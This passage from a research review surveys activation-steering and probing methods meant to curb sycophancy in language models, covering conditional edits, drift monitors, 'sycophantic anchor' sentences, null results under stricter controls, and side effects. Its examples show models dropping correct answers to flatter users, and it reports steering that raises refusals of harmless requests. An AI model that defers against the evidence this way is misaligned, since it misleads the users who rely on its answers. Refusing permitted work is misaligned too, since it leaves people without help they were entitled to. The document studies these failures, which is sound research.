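| Shifting those heads along the new direction | 48.1% | 32.5% |

Path patching is a form of activation patching that follows an effect along particular connections. The choice of heads and direction both mattered. The direction from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an earlier method for finding truthful directions, gave lower accuracy than removing heads, while the CAA direction came within 0.3 points of the new direction on average.

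Average accuracy also rose under the three hints other than the worst one, from 45.8% to 53.3%. At least one of those three points towards the truth, so the rise is some evidence that the edit doesn't simply make the model reject whatever the user suggests. It also means that part of the improvement may be a general gain in accuracy rather than a loss of deference.

With the same settings, the edit raised accuracy on other question sets when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 56.2% on MMLU and from 54.6% to 66.6% on the trivia set TriviaQA, but only from 25.6% to 30.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. These figures don't separate resistance to pushback from better first answers. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed more than about 32 heads or made the shift too strong.

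Developers could save either edit with the language model, so neither needs anything extra at run time. But the causal model treats every effect of the user's preference as an error, which is wrong when the user has information that the language model lacks.

### Scaling the correction to the user's influence

*THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares constant and conditional edits in three mixture-of-experts models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Granite). In these models, an MLP layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

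They start by measuring how far a stated belief shifts the answer. Let s be the sycophancy logit. Then

belief push = s(with the belief) − s(without the belief).

If s is 2.5 with the belief and 1.0 without it, the push is 1.5. The sycophancy logit alone would include the preference the model had without the belief. A push of zero means the belief has no effect, and a negative push means the model moves away from the user's view.

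Hassani and colleagues compute the belief direction d from a similar comparison, averaging the change in activation when the belief is added to a question. They supply the same answer in both versions, which keeps out the differences between answers that can enter a CAA direction. They then swapped activations between matched prompts and traced the belief's effect to the upper half of the layers, where eight to thirteen heads per model accounted for much of it. They also found responsible experts in OLMoE and Granite but none in Qwen, whose shared experts process every token and so can't show up as a difference in routing.

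At these locations, they tested three edits to a component's output o, where v is the belief direction rescaled to length 1:

- constant subtraction, o′ = o − c‖d‖v
- conditional subtraction, o′ = o − c(o · v)v
- a learned gate, o′ = o − a(o)cd, where a small trained function a(o) between 0 and 1 sets the size of the correction

With c = 1, conditional subtraction is the same as projection ablation. If ‖d‖ is 2 and two activations score 3 and 0.1 along the direction, the constant edit lowers the scores to 1 and −1.9. The conditional edit lowers both to 0. Only the constant edit changes the second activation much, even though that activation barely represented a belief.

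The table gives the results for OLMoE, Qwen and Granite, in that order. The last three columns show each benchmark score as a percentage of the unedited model's. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Edit | Belief push removed | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction | 42%, 31%, 38% | 72%, 65%, 75% | 92%, 93%, 99% | 101%, 98%, 93% |
| Conditional subtraction | 77%, 87%, 60% | 100%, 92%, 103% | 86%, 85%, 80% | 102%, 86%, 66% |
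| Learned gate | 90%, 63%, 32% | 115%, 111%, 115% | 82%, 85%, 89% | 98%, 96%, 96% |

Conditional subtraction removed more of the push than constant subtraction in every model and preserved GSM8K scores much better. Steering the router away from the experts responsible for the push removed only 23 to 41% of it and lowered GSM8K scores to 68 to 85% of their original values. Telling the models to be objective increased the push by 8 to 29%.

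Hassani and colleagues conclude that conditional edits give a better trade-off, but both conditional edits lowered MMLU scores more than the constant one did, perhaps partly because they usually removed more of the push. The losses are substantial. If a model that scored 50% on MMLU kept 82% of its score, it would fall to 41%, more than a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing.

MMLU questions contain no user belief, so an edit that acted only on beliefs would not change the model's answers to them. The likely problem is that neutral activations can also have a sizeable score along the belief direction, which conditional subtraction then sets to zero as though it came from the user. The gate had the same problem, even though its training penalized changing neutral answers and losing knowledge.

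All three edits act only at the token where the model chooses between options, so the results give little evidence about longer replies. Subtracting too much could also push the model away from the user's belief. Because the trigger is the belief itself, an edit can respond just as strongly to a correct belief as to a wrong one. None of the tests measured whether the edited models still accepted a correct suggestion.

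### Monitoring the reasoning as it unfolds

If a reasoning model adopts the user's view while it reasons, checking it only at the answer is too late. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore check the model's activations at intervals during reasoning in *MONICA*. They found it hard to distinguish deferential from independent reasoning over a whole response because only a few sentences showed the difference. They had another language model extract those sentences from the early, middle and late parts of each response, then used them to build 2,000 examples of each kind of reasoning.

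Linear probes trained on these examples give a drift score between 0 and 1, computed from the average activation over the most recent tokens. When the highest score among the monitored layers passes a threshold, the system steers the following text away from sycophancy with a strength of

α = α_min + (α_max − α_min) × average drift score.

If the steering strength α ranges from 0.5 to 2 and the average score is 0.8, α would be 1.7. Below the threshold, α starts at α_min, so the steering is never fully off unless α_min is zero.

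Hu and colleagues tested three reasoning models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They combined four kinds of misleading cue with MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). Only one kind of cue was a user's suggestion. The others included leaked metadata that appeared to reveal the answer. Compared with four alternatives, the method ranked first or second on 33 of 48 measures, where chance would give about 19. It didn't always lower deference, however. For user suggestions, the table compares it with ordinary steering along a persona vector, averaged over the three models:

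| Questions | Correct answers, persona vector | Correct answers, drift-based steering | User's wrong answer chosen, persona vector | User's wrong answer chosen, drift-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 32.8% | 43.8% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| GPQA | 34.7% | 35.5% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| MMLU | 39.7% | 42.7% | 36.8% | 34.2% |

With drift-based steering, the models gave more correct answers on all three sets. But they chose the user's wrong answer less often only on MMLU, and on AIME they chose it more often. Much of the benefit may therefore come from less damage to the models' reasoning, which is still a good reason to avoid constant steering.

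The two methods also use different directions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of monitoring. A separate, more direct test compared the same kind of steering with and without the monitor. On MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate with the monitor for all four cues.

### Finding the sentence that commits the model

*Sycophantic Anchors* looks for the exact sentence after which a reasoning model is likely to agree with the user. For each sentence, the researchers let the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

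importance = accuracy from before the sentence − accuracy from after it.

If 14 of 20 continuations are correct without the sentence and 3 of 20 are correct with it, the sentence's importance is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor.

In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at tectonic plate boundaries. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but then writes that, given what happened to the village, it is leaning towards tidal waves. At that sentence, the log-probability ratio between the correct answer and the user's answer falls from 5.4 to −2.4.

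In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87% of deferential reasoning traces contained at least one strong anchor, mostly in the first 5 to 15% of the text. Finding anchors this way required generating more than 200,000 continuations for 509 conversations, which is far too slow for a chatbot. A linear probe on the activation at the end of a sentence is a much faster substitute. Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that commit the model to the correct answer with 74 to 85% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes).

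Accuracy was only 55 to 68% at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, so a system that checks just once at the start would miss much of the deference. This supports the repeated checks in MONICA.

Reading activations isn't always worth the trouble. With a looser definition of anchors, a simple classifier based on the words of the sentence did as well as the probe in one model and better in another:

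| Model | Probe | Words alone |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Falcon combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a separate running state. *Sycophantic Anchors* suggests that the signal sits in that state, where the probes can't read it. A simpler explanation is that the word classifier uses the whole sentence, while the probe uses only its last token. The Falcon results are also inconsistent, since the paper reports 79.3% accuracy for a probe at layer 34 in one place and chance accuracy at the same layer in another.

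The researchers propose either rewriting the text from a detected anchor onward or steering in proportion to the anchor's predicted strength, but they haven't tested either method. Rewriting would have the advantage of replacing the harmful sentence, whereas MONICA steers only what comes next, so the model can still build on that sentence.

### When the trigger is wrong

The methods differ in what they require while the model runs and in the damage they do when they act at the wrong time:

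| Method | Needed at run time | Trigger | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing one matrix | Nothing extra | None, though the effect depends on the input | Weakens other uses of the same direction |
| Removing or shifting heads | At most a stored shift | None | Discards useful hints from the user |
| Conditional subtraction or learned gate | A small calculation at the answer token | Signs of a belief in the activation | Changes answers when the user has stated no belief |
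| Drift-based steering | Probes at regular intervals | Drift score above a threshold | Disturbs sound reasoning, or steers too weakly after a missed signal |
| Rewriting at anchors (untested) | A probe after each sentence | A predicted anchor | Rewrites a harmless sentence, or keeps a harmful one |

False alarms could be common. The Llama probe had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% at telling anchors from neutral sentences, and about one sentence in five was an anchor. If the probe is equally accurate on both kinds, then in every 100 sentences it would flag 15.5 of the 20 anchors and 18 of the 80 neutral sentences, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

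Even so, an imperfect trigger can be better than none. Buchan's constant push prevented 89 of every 100 sycophantic agreements, but also 20 of every 100 correct ones. A trigger that was right 77.5% of the time would reduce these numbers to about 69 and 4.5. If both kinds of agreement were equally common and equally important, the constant push would do slightly better, with a net gain (sycophantic agreements prevented minus correct ones prevented) of 69 against 64.5. If correct agreements were twice as common, the trigger would do better, with a net gain of 60 against 49.

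This calculation assumes that the trigger can distinguish sycophantic agreement from correct agreement. A detector that responds to any opinion would act just as often when the user is right, and would keep most of the drawbacks of constant steering. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) comes closer to targeting this distinction by training detectors on labelled conversation turns to recognize false claims and pressure from the user. But detecting false claims requires knowledge of the facts, and the detector is most likely to fail on questions where the model is unsure and the user's view might be worth considering.

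## Which findings survive stricter controls and new settings?

Researchers often compute a deference direction from a few dozen or a few hundred examples, while each activation contains thousands of numbers. This makes it easy to find a direction that separates those examples but not new ones. A direction can also be real but work only with one kind of prompt or in one model.

### A direction that disappeared

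Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether activations show that a model is about to give in to pushback. They recorded the residual stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B at the last token of the prompt, after the pushback and before the reply. They challenged each answer with four different scripts, and a model often held its answer under one script but gave in under another. For each such question, they subtracted the average activation when the model held from the average when it gave in, then averaged these differences over the questions to get a direction. Comparing activations on the same question keeps its topic out of the direction.

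A pilot with Qwen used 26 cases in which the model gave in and 26 in which it held firm, from 13 questions. The direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.81, meaning that a random case of giving in scored higher than a random case of holding firm 81% of the time. But this AUROC came from the same 52 cases used to compute the direction. On questions left out of the computation, it was about 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

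The false success arises because each activation has 1,536 dimensions, about 30 for every case in the pilot. A difference in means contains a small share of every example, so each example is partly scored against itself. Suppose the activations were pure noise, with a variance of 1 in each dimension. An example in the first group would contribute 1/26 of itself to the direction, raising its own score by about 1,536/26, or 59, while an example in the second group would be subtracted, lowering its own score by the same amount. The other 51 examples would typically shift each score by only about 11, so the two groups would separate almost perfectly even though nothing distinguishes them. Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, so the same effect is weaker in them.

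Two other results were warning signs. The pilot direction scored 0.7 to 0.8 at every layer, although deference is unlikely to be equally visible throughout the network. The AUROC on the cases used to compute the direction also fell from 0.79 to 0.62 as the sample grew from 52 to 355 cases.

### Four controls

Aamir and Bin Adil used four controls to separate a real direction from this kind of artefact:

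- **Held-out questions.** They computed the direction without one question, scored that question's cases, and repeated this for every question. Leaving out single cases would not be enough, because cases from the same question have nearly identical text.
- **Shuffled labels.** They randomly reassigned the labels within each question and reran the analysis, 20 times in all. A real direction should beat the average score from these meaningless labels by at least two standard deviations.
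- **A positive control.** They used the same method to distinguish prompts with pushback from prompts without it. If the method failed here, a failure to find deference would mean little.
- **A preset bar.** They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70.

The table gives the results from the full sample:

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used to compute the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
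| Held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled labels, average | 0.504 | 0.487 |
| Score needed to beat shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model came near 0.70. Qwen's direction scored slightly higher than the shuffled labels, but its score was the best of 28 layers. The shuffled average is so close to 0.5 that it probably doesn't include a similar choice of the best layer, so the difference could be due to chance.

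The positive control was very easy because pushback makes a prompt longer and changes its format. It shows that the method can find a large difference, but not that it can find a subtle one. Aamir and Bin Adil argue that a direction with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have cleared the shuffled-label threshold comfortably. Adding an artificial signal of that strength to the activations would test this.

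*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) applies similar controls to probes that predict whether an AI agent will fail at a task. It keeps all attempts at the same task together when splitting the data, and it tests the method on random noise. The noise test is an easy way to expose the problem in the pilot, because any score above chance on noise must come from the method.

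Small samples can also mislead about behaviour. In Aamir and Bin Adil's pilot, Qwen abandoned its answer without choosing another in five cases, all after the script "Everyone I've asked says that's wrong. Could you double-check?" The difference from the other scripts was statistically significant, and the request to double-check was a plausible explanation. In the larger experiment, only two of nine such cases came after that script.

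### What the null result leaves open

The result concerns two small models, one token position and one linear direction. A signal could still exist in larger models, in individual attention heads, in a combination of several directions, or in activations during the reply. Genadi and colleagues, for example, had more success steering selected heads than steering the residual stream.

Aamir and Bin Adil did not edit the models, because they had planned to only if a direction passed the 0.70 threshold. Their result therefore doesn't show that steering would fail. A direction can affect deference without predicting when it happens. All the cases they compared contained pushback, so any signal that was equally strong in every case would have cancelled out in the subtraction. Such a signal could still push the model towards giving in, and whether it gave in could depend on how confident it was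 in its first answer. One way to test this would be to remove the direction that marks the presence of pushback.

### Predicting deference or recognizing it

Some other studies report almost perfect probes. Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguished false from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97, and Genadi and colleagues reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma-3-4B. Timing probably explains much of the difference from Aamir and Bin Adil's result.

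Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded activations at the end of a scripted reply, after the model had processed the agreement. They compared their probes with a random-label baseline, so overfitting is not the main concern. Genadi and colleagues used whole conversations that included the second answer. In their published example, the deferring and steadfast conversations are identical until that answer begins. No probe could tell such a pair apart before then, because later tokens can't affect earlier activations. If their other examples have the same form, the 99.6% must come from activations recorded during the second answer.

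Probes that read activations before the reply have had mixed results:

| Study | Model | What the probe predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Giving in to pushback | 0.58 |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Llama-3.2-1B | Giving in to pushback | 0.55 |
| He and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Changing the answer after "You are wrong" | 0.51 to 0.58 |
| He and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Changing the answer after "Think again" | 0.88 to 0.89 |
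| Buchan | Llama-3-8B | Agreeing with the user's statement | 0.72 to 0.81 |

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeated the same short message over nine turns of a conversation about a mathematics problem. They used probes to predict whether the model would change its answer on the next turn. For "You are wrong", the message closest to ordinary pushback, the probes scored near chance in the same model for which Genadi and colleagues reported 99.6%.

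The high score for "Think again" was already present at layer 3 of 26. A signal that early may reflect something simple about the conversation, such as how often the model had switched answers before. Some of the changes were also corrections of wrong answers. The results from He and colleagues have no error bars.

In Buchan's tests, probes scored above 0.70 on topics left out of their training. But the statements ranged from "cats are better than dogs" to "the Earth is flat", so a probe could predict agreement by detecting that a statement is false, without detecting whether the model is about to drop a correct answer it would otherwise give.

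Probes that work only during the reply can still be useful for monitoring, as in MONICA, but they don't show that the model was already set to defer when the user finished writing.

### Steering that pushes some inputs the wrong way

An edit can reduce deference on average while increasing it for some users. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, including Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy questions.

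A question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the target answer's logit minus the other answer's logit, measured at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If the difference is −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 without steering and 2 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the target answer.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half the questions had a negative slope. An average can hide these negative slopes. If half the questions have a slope of 2 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average is 0.5 and the vector looks modestly useful. In some datasets, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them negative. Where the slopes are centred on zero, a large share of negative slopes means only that the vector does little.

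Part of the variation in steerability came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was option A and others when it was option B, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when computing every vector. This differs from a model's ordinary preference for a letter, because steerability measures how much the vector changes the model's preference. Testing each question in both orders cancels a letter preference, but it can hide cases where steering works in only one order.

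*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) looked for signs of unreliable steering in the examples used to compute the vector. Across 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs have differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average, the steering vector, is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) give the same steering vector, but it describes them poorly because each has a cosine of only 0.45 with it.

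Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations were further apart along the direction. Developers could check both properties before steering, but they should use held-out examples because small samples exaggerate the separation.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that it may also be unreliable when a dataset combines several behaviours that the model represents separately. This is a concern for sycophancy because there is evidence that praise, false agreement and genuine agreement have different directions.

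### New prompts and new models

Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors on prompts with added instructions to show more or less of a behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts generally worked on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The effects were weaker on average, and they tended to transfer less well when the added instruction had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, although this relationship was weak. That could be a problem in practice, because steering is meant to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

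Evidence on deference itself is similarly mixed. The opinion heads identified by Chen and colleagues carried over to several kinds of stated opinion but only partly to bare pushback. Steering transferred between factual and opinion deference much better in Gemma than in Llama. Genadi and colleagues' edit had smaller effects on MMLU and ARC than on Llama's original questions. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that their persona vectors still need a steering strength tuned to each task.

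The deference that steering sharply reduced in Buchan's experiments came largely from the wording of the prompt. The original prompt told Llama-3-8B to act as a friend having a casual conversation, and the model agreed with both sides on matters of taste 93% of the time. With neutral wording, this fell to 5% without any steering, and it fell to 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment.

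At the same strength, the direction from the casual prompt also reduced agreement with correct facts by 30% under the neutral prompt, compared with 3% under the casual one. Testing an edit only with the kind of prompt that produced its direction can therefore underestimate the edit's side effects.

The method also transferred poorly to Mistral-7B, where steering lowered agreement on sycophantic topics only from 96% to 85%, a much smaller drop than in Llama at the same nominal strength. Steering with a random direction did not reproduce the Llama result. Buchan's direction reduced agreement by 74.6 points more on sycophantic topics than on correct facts, compared with 7.3 points more for a random direction tested on some of the topics.

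### Beliefs stored in memory

Some assistants store notes about a user and add them to later prompts, so a user's mistaken belief can influence an answer even when the user doesn't mention it. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, from October 2026, tests whether steering helps in this setting. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini, each along a direction computed from replies to stated beliefs. The test questions came from a separate benchmark, in which the stored notes could contain a misconception, contradict the evidence or be irrelevant to the question.

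The experiments covered ten steering strengths, three of them negative, and five ways of handling the memories. One was a filter, in which another language model decided whether to keep, rewrite or drop each memory. Three judge models graded the answers.

Reversing the direction did not reliably suppress deference. The most promising result was in Llama with the filter, where a strength of −1.5 lowered the sycophancy rate (the share of answers that misused a memory, averaged over the three judges) from 35.80% to 31.32%. The rate fell under all three judges, but none of the drops was statistically significant. Of 600 comparisons between negative steering and no steering, none showed a significant reduction after correction for multiple testing, and two showed significant increases.

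Reversing the direction may still have had some effect, because the comparison in Llama used only 149 questions and a drop of four or five points would be hard to detect. But under every judge, the 95% confidence intervals rule out a reduction of more than about a third, so any effect was smaller than in Genadi and colleagues' Llama experiment, where steering halved deference.

Adding the direction had a clearer effect. It significantly increased sycophancy on factual questions under all three judges for Phi and Mistral, and under two of them for Qwen. The same asymmetry appeared in the earlier experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma.

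Choosing a different layer probably wouldn't have solved the problem. A later test covered eight depths in each model, using 60 questions and one judge. In Qwen, Phi and Mistral, subtracting the direction didn't reduce sycophancy at any layer where the text stayed readable. Llama seemed to improve at layers 18 to 24, but 5 to 47% of its answers there were unusable, and its accuracy was only 3 to 15%. Counting only sycophantic answers would have made this look like a success. At stronger settings, Mistral and Llama stopped producing usable text.

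The choice of judge could change the measured rate of sycophancy more than the edit did. When Phi answered without any memories or steering, one judge labelled 6.67% of its answers sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 35.30% of the same answers that way. GPT-4o-mini counted one answer as endorsing a misconception even though the answer explained that camels' humps store mainly fat, not water.

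Filtering the memories was more dependable. Without steering, the filter lowered sycophancy on factual questions in all four models, and the drop was significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and judge. Llama's average accuracy was 44.0% with the filter and 13.5% when the researchers removed every memory, including useful ones.

The study can't show why steering failed. The researchers averaged activations over replies that already agreed with or corrected the user, so the direction may capture the wording of those replies more than what causes them. They tested the direction only with stored memories, and it might work better when the user states a belief directly. They also didn't compare it with a random direction or check whether it changed agreement with true statements.

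### A checklist for a claimed direction

These results suggest some questions to ask of any study that claims to have found a deference direction:

- Does the direction work on questions that the researchers didn't use to compute it?
- Does it clearly beat shuffled labels, with the best layer chosen in the same way for both?
- Did the researchers record activations before the reply or during it?
- Does the edit reduce deference more than random directions of the same strength?
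- Do the results include the unedited model, accuracy and the share of unusable answers?
- What happens when the user is right?
- How many individual answers move in the wrong direction?
- Does the edit still work with new wording, other questions and another model, without further tuning?

A study may pass some of these tests and fail others, as Buchan's does.

### Larger models and longer conversations

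Most successful attempts to reduce deference by steering have used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Kelkar and colleagues extended this to models with 27 and 32 billion. Vennemeyer and colleagues found similar directions in Llama-3.3-70B, but steered only models with up to 30 billion parameters. Pandey edited models with 70 billion parameters, but those edits increased agreement with users who were wrong. Whether steering can reliably reduce deference at 70 billion parameters is still an open question, and results from small models are weak evidence either way.

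There is less evidence from open-ended conversations, because most experiments use only one stated opinion or one round of pushback. Deference often appears later. *FIGS* (2026) evaluates conversations with five replies from the assistant. Only 6% of the sycophancy failures its judge identified were in the first reply, compared with the 20% expected if they were spread evenly. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives an example in which a model corrects the claim that swimming after eating causes dangerous cramps, holds its position through three rounds of pushback, and gives in on the fifth turn. A test with one round of pushback would have missed this failure.

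Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B in unscripted conversations where the user kept relying on a false assumption. They used SYCON-Bench, which records the turn, from 0 to 5, at which the model first fails to challenge the assumption. Adding the false-agreement direction made the model fail 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement direction. The two directions differed much less in how often the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 and 0.10 times respectively. The directions were also computed from SYCON-Bench replies, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from simpler questions. And because they steered towards deference, it doesn't show that the opposite edit would help a model hold out longer.

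*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers a better design for such a test, although it targets honesty and compassion rather than deference. The researchers steer one copy of Llama-3.3-70B while an unsteered copy plays the user for five or ten turns. They choose the steering strengths from single-turn results, then track whether the steered model starts repeating itself over the conversation. The same design could test whether an edit against deference lasts without making the model stubborn, if one simulated user kept insisting on a false claim and another offered a correct one.

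## What else changes when deference is reduced?

An edit meant to reduce a model's deference to users can have four kinds of side effect. The model may reject correct claims, lose fluency or ability, become harsher in tone, or keep deferring in less noticeable ways. A test for one of these can easily miss the others.

### Rejecting correct claims and good evidence

When Buchan steered Llama-3-8B against sycophancy, the model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round. Buchan's measurements suggest that the network represents agreement about facts differently from agreement about tastes. The main dimensions along which activations varied for the two kinds of agreement overlapped about half as much as those for random splits of the same data (0.15 against 0.32, where 1 means identical). But the steering direction lay almost equally within both sets of dimensions, so it could not target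 one kind of agreement alone. Vennemeyer and colleagues did change false agreement more than genuine agreement, though the practical benefit was small.

Users can also be right because they bring evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two rates in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

- the yielding rate, which is the sycophancy rate after "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?", where X is wrong
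- the updating rate, which is the share of wrong answers that become correct after a reference note containing evidence

Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model to keep its correct answers under pressure. The table shows the changes in Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. In the last column, the user presents the same note as their own claim.

| Questions | Yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's claim |
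|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| PopQA (facts about often obscure subjects) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| AQuA (algebra) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On the fact-checking questions, the model lost more of its ability to use evidence than it gained in resistance to pressure. On PopQA, it improved at both. Across all four models, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 model-dataset combinations, and Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in nine of these. Some of the losses they count are small, such as the 3 points on TruthfulQA.

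A model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence. Before any training, Qwen3-8B yielded to pressure in 17.1% of cases on average but updated on a reference note in 53.7%. Gemma-3-4B yielded almost three times as often, at 49.9%, but its updating rate was only about 6 points higher. However, training or steering a model against pressure may not produce this combination.

### Can steering separate pressure from evidence?

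Ma and colleagues also computed a direction for each behaviour. The yielding direction is the average change in activation when the user's pressure is added to the conversation, and the updating direction is the average change when the evidence is added. The cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.40 and 0.84, depending on the model and dataset. They take this as a sign that the two behaviours share a mechanism.

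The cosine may overstate how much the two directions share. Both directions compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that has none, so both include the effect that any follow-up message has on the activations. Repeating the comparison with a neutral message, such as "Please repeat your answer", would show how much of the similarity comes from that effect.

To reduce interference, Ma and colleagues used projection ablation to remove from each direction the part that lies along the other. Steering along the new yielding direction doesn't change an activation's score along the original updating direction, but the edit could still change updating through its effects on later layers.

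The TruthfulQA tests covered 36 combinations of model, location and steering objective. A result counted as selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved for both versions of the note. Five results were selective with the original directions and ten with the separated ones. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points, while updating rose by 4.5 points for the reference note and 1.5 for the user's claim. These gains are probably overestimates because they come from the best of several settings. In Qwen3-8B, even the best setting left yielding unchanged.

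General benchmarks can completely miss that a model has become worse at updating on new information. The models that Shapira and colleagues edited responded less to reliable sources but did about as well as before on reading, factual recall and code. They could also still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from a few examples in the prompt, so they had not simply lost the ability to use context.

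### Damage to fluency and ability

Strong steering can damage the model's writing even when the user has stated no belief. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) explains that a single large edit, or edits that accumulate over many tokens, can push activations away from their normal lengths and directions. The text then becomes less fluent and more repetitive, and its perplexity rises.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

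perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token).

If a model gives every token of a passage a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If steering lowers those probabilities to 0.25, the perplexity doubles to 4. A large rise in perplexity on ordinary text means the edit has made the model worse at predicting language in general.

One remedy in *A Coin Flip Per Token* is to rescale each steered activation to its original length. Another is to keep its score along the steering direction within a set range. Both remedies consistently helped in tests on toxicity, fear and sadness. However, rescaling can also change parts of the activation that steering left unchanged. For example, if steering changes the activation (3, 4) to (6, 4), restoring the original length of 5 gives about (4.2, 2.8), which lowers the second number from 4 to about 2.8.

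The damage also depends on the direction of steering. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering the opposite way, towards anger, produced mostly garbled profanity. A strength that is safe for increasing a behaviour may therefore be unsafe for reducing it. Steering along unusual directions can fail too. In one of Kelkar and colleagues' tests, strong steering towards a Pacifist role made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth".

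### Changes in other behaviours

Milder steering can leave a text readable and still change its style. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours, such as giving thorough answers or disclosing uncertainty, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They steered along one behaviour's direction at five strengths and had a judge model score every reply on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line to the scores:

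side effect = slope of the score × width of the range of strengths.

If a behaviour's score rises by 0.1 points for each unit of strength and the text stays readable over a range of 2 units, the side effect is 0.2 points.

Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for steering along random directions. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects, with models either taking more initiative and explaining more, or becoming terser. An edit that reduces deference could have a similar effect, so it is worth checking whether the model explains more or less afterwards.

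Researchers sometimes use the cosine similarity between two steering directions to predict whether steering one behaviour will change the other. Ong and colleagues found that this measure explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refined version explained only 23%. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict side effects that depend on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness.

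Their alternative is to estimate how a steering vector v changes as it passes through later layers, then apply a probe for the other behaviour:

predicted side effect = (Wv) · r.

Here r is the probe, and W is a matrix fitted to activations from ordinary, unsteered text. For the side effects this method predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method is useful for deciding what to test, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the tests.

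Steering that reduces sycophancy can also increase refusals. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) steers models along arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Lowering arousal reduced agreement with users' opinions from 97% to 84% on questions about language research, but only from 69% to 65% on philosophy questions. It also made the model refuse more requests. If some of those requests were harmless, the steering also made the model less helpful.

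### Does less deference mean less warmth?

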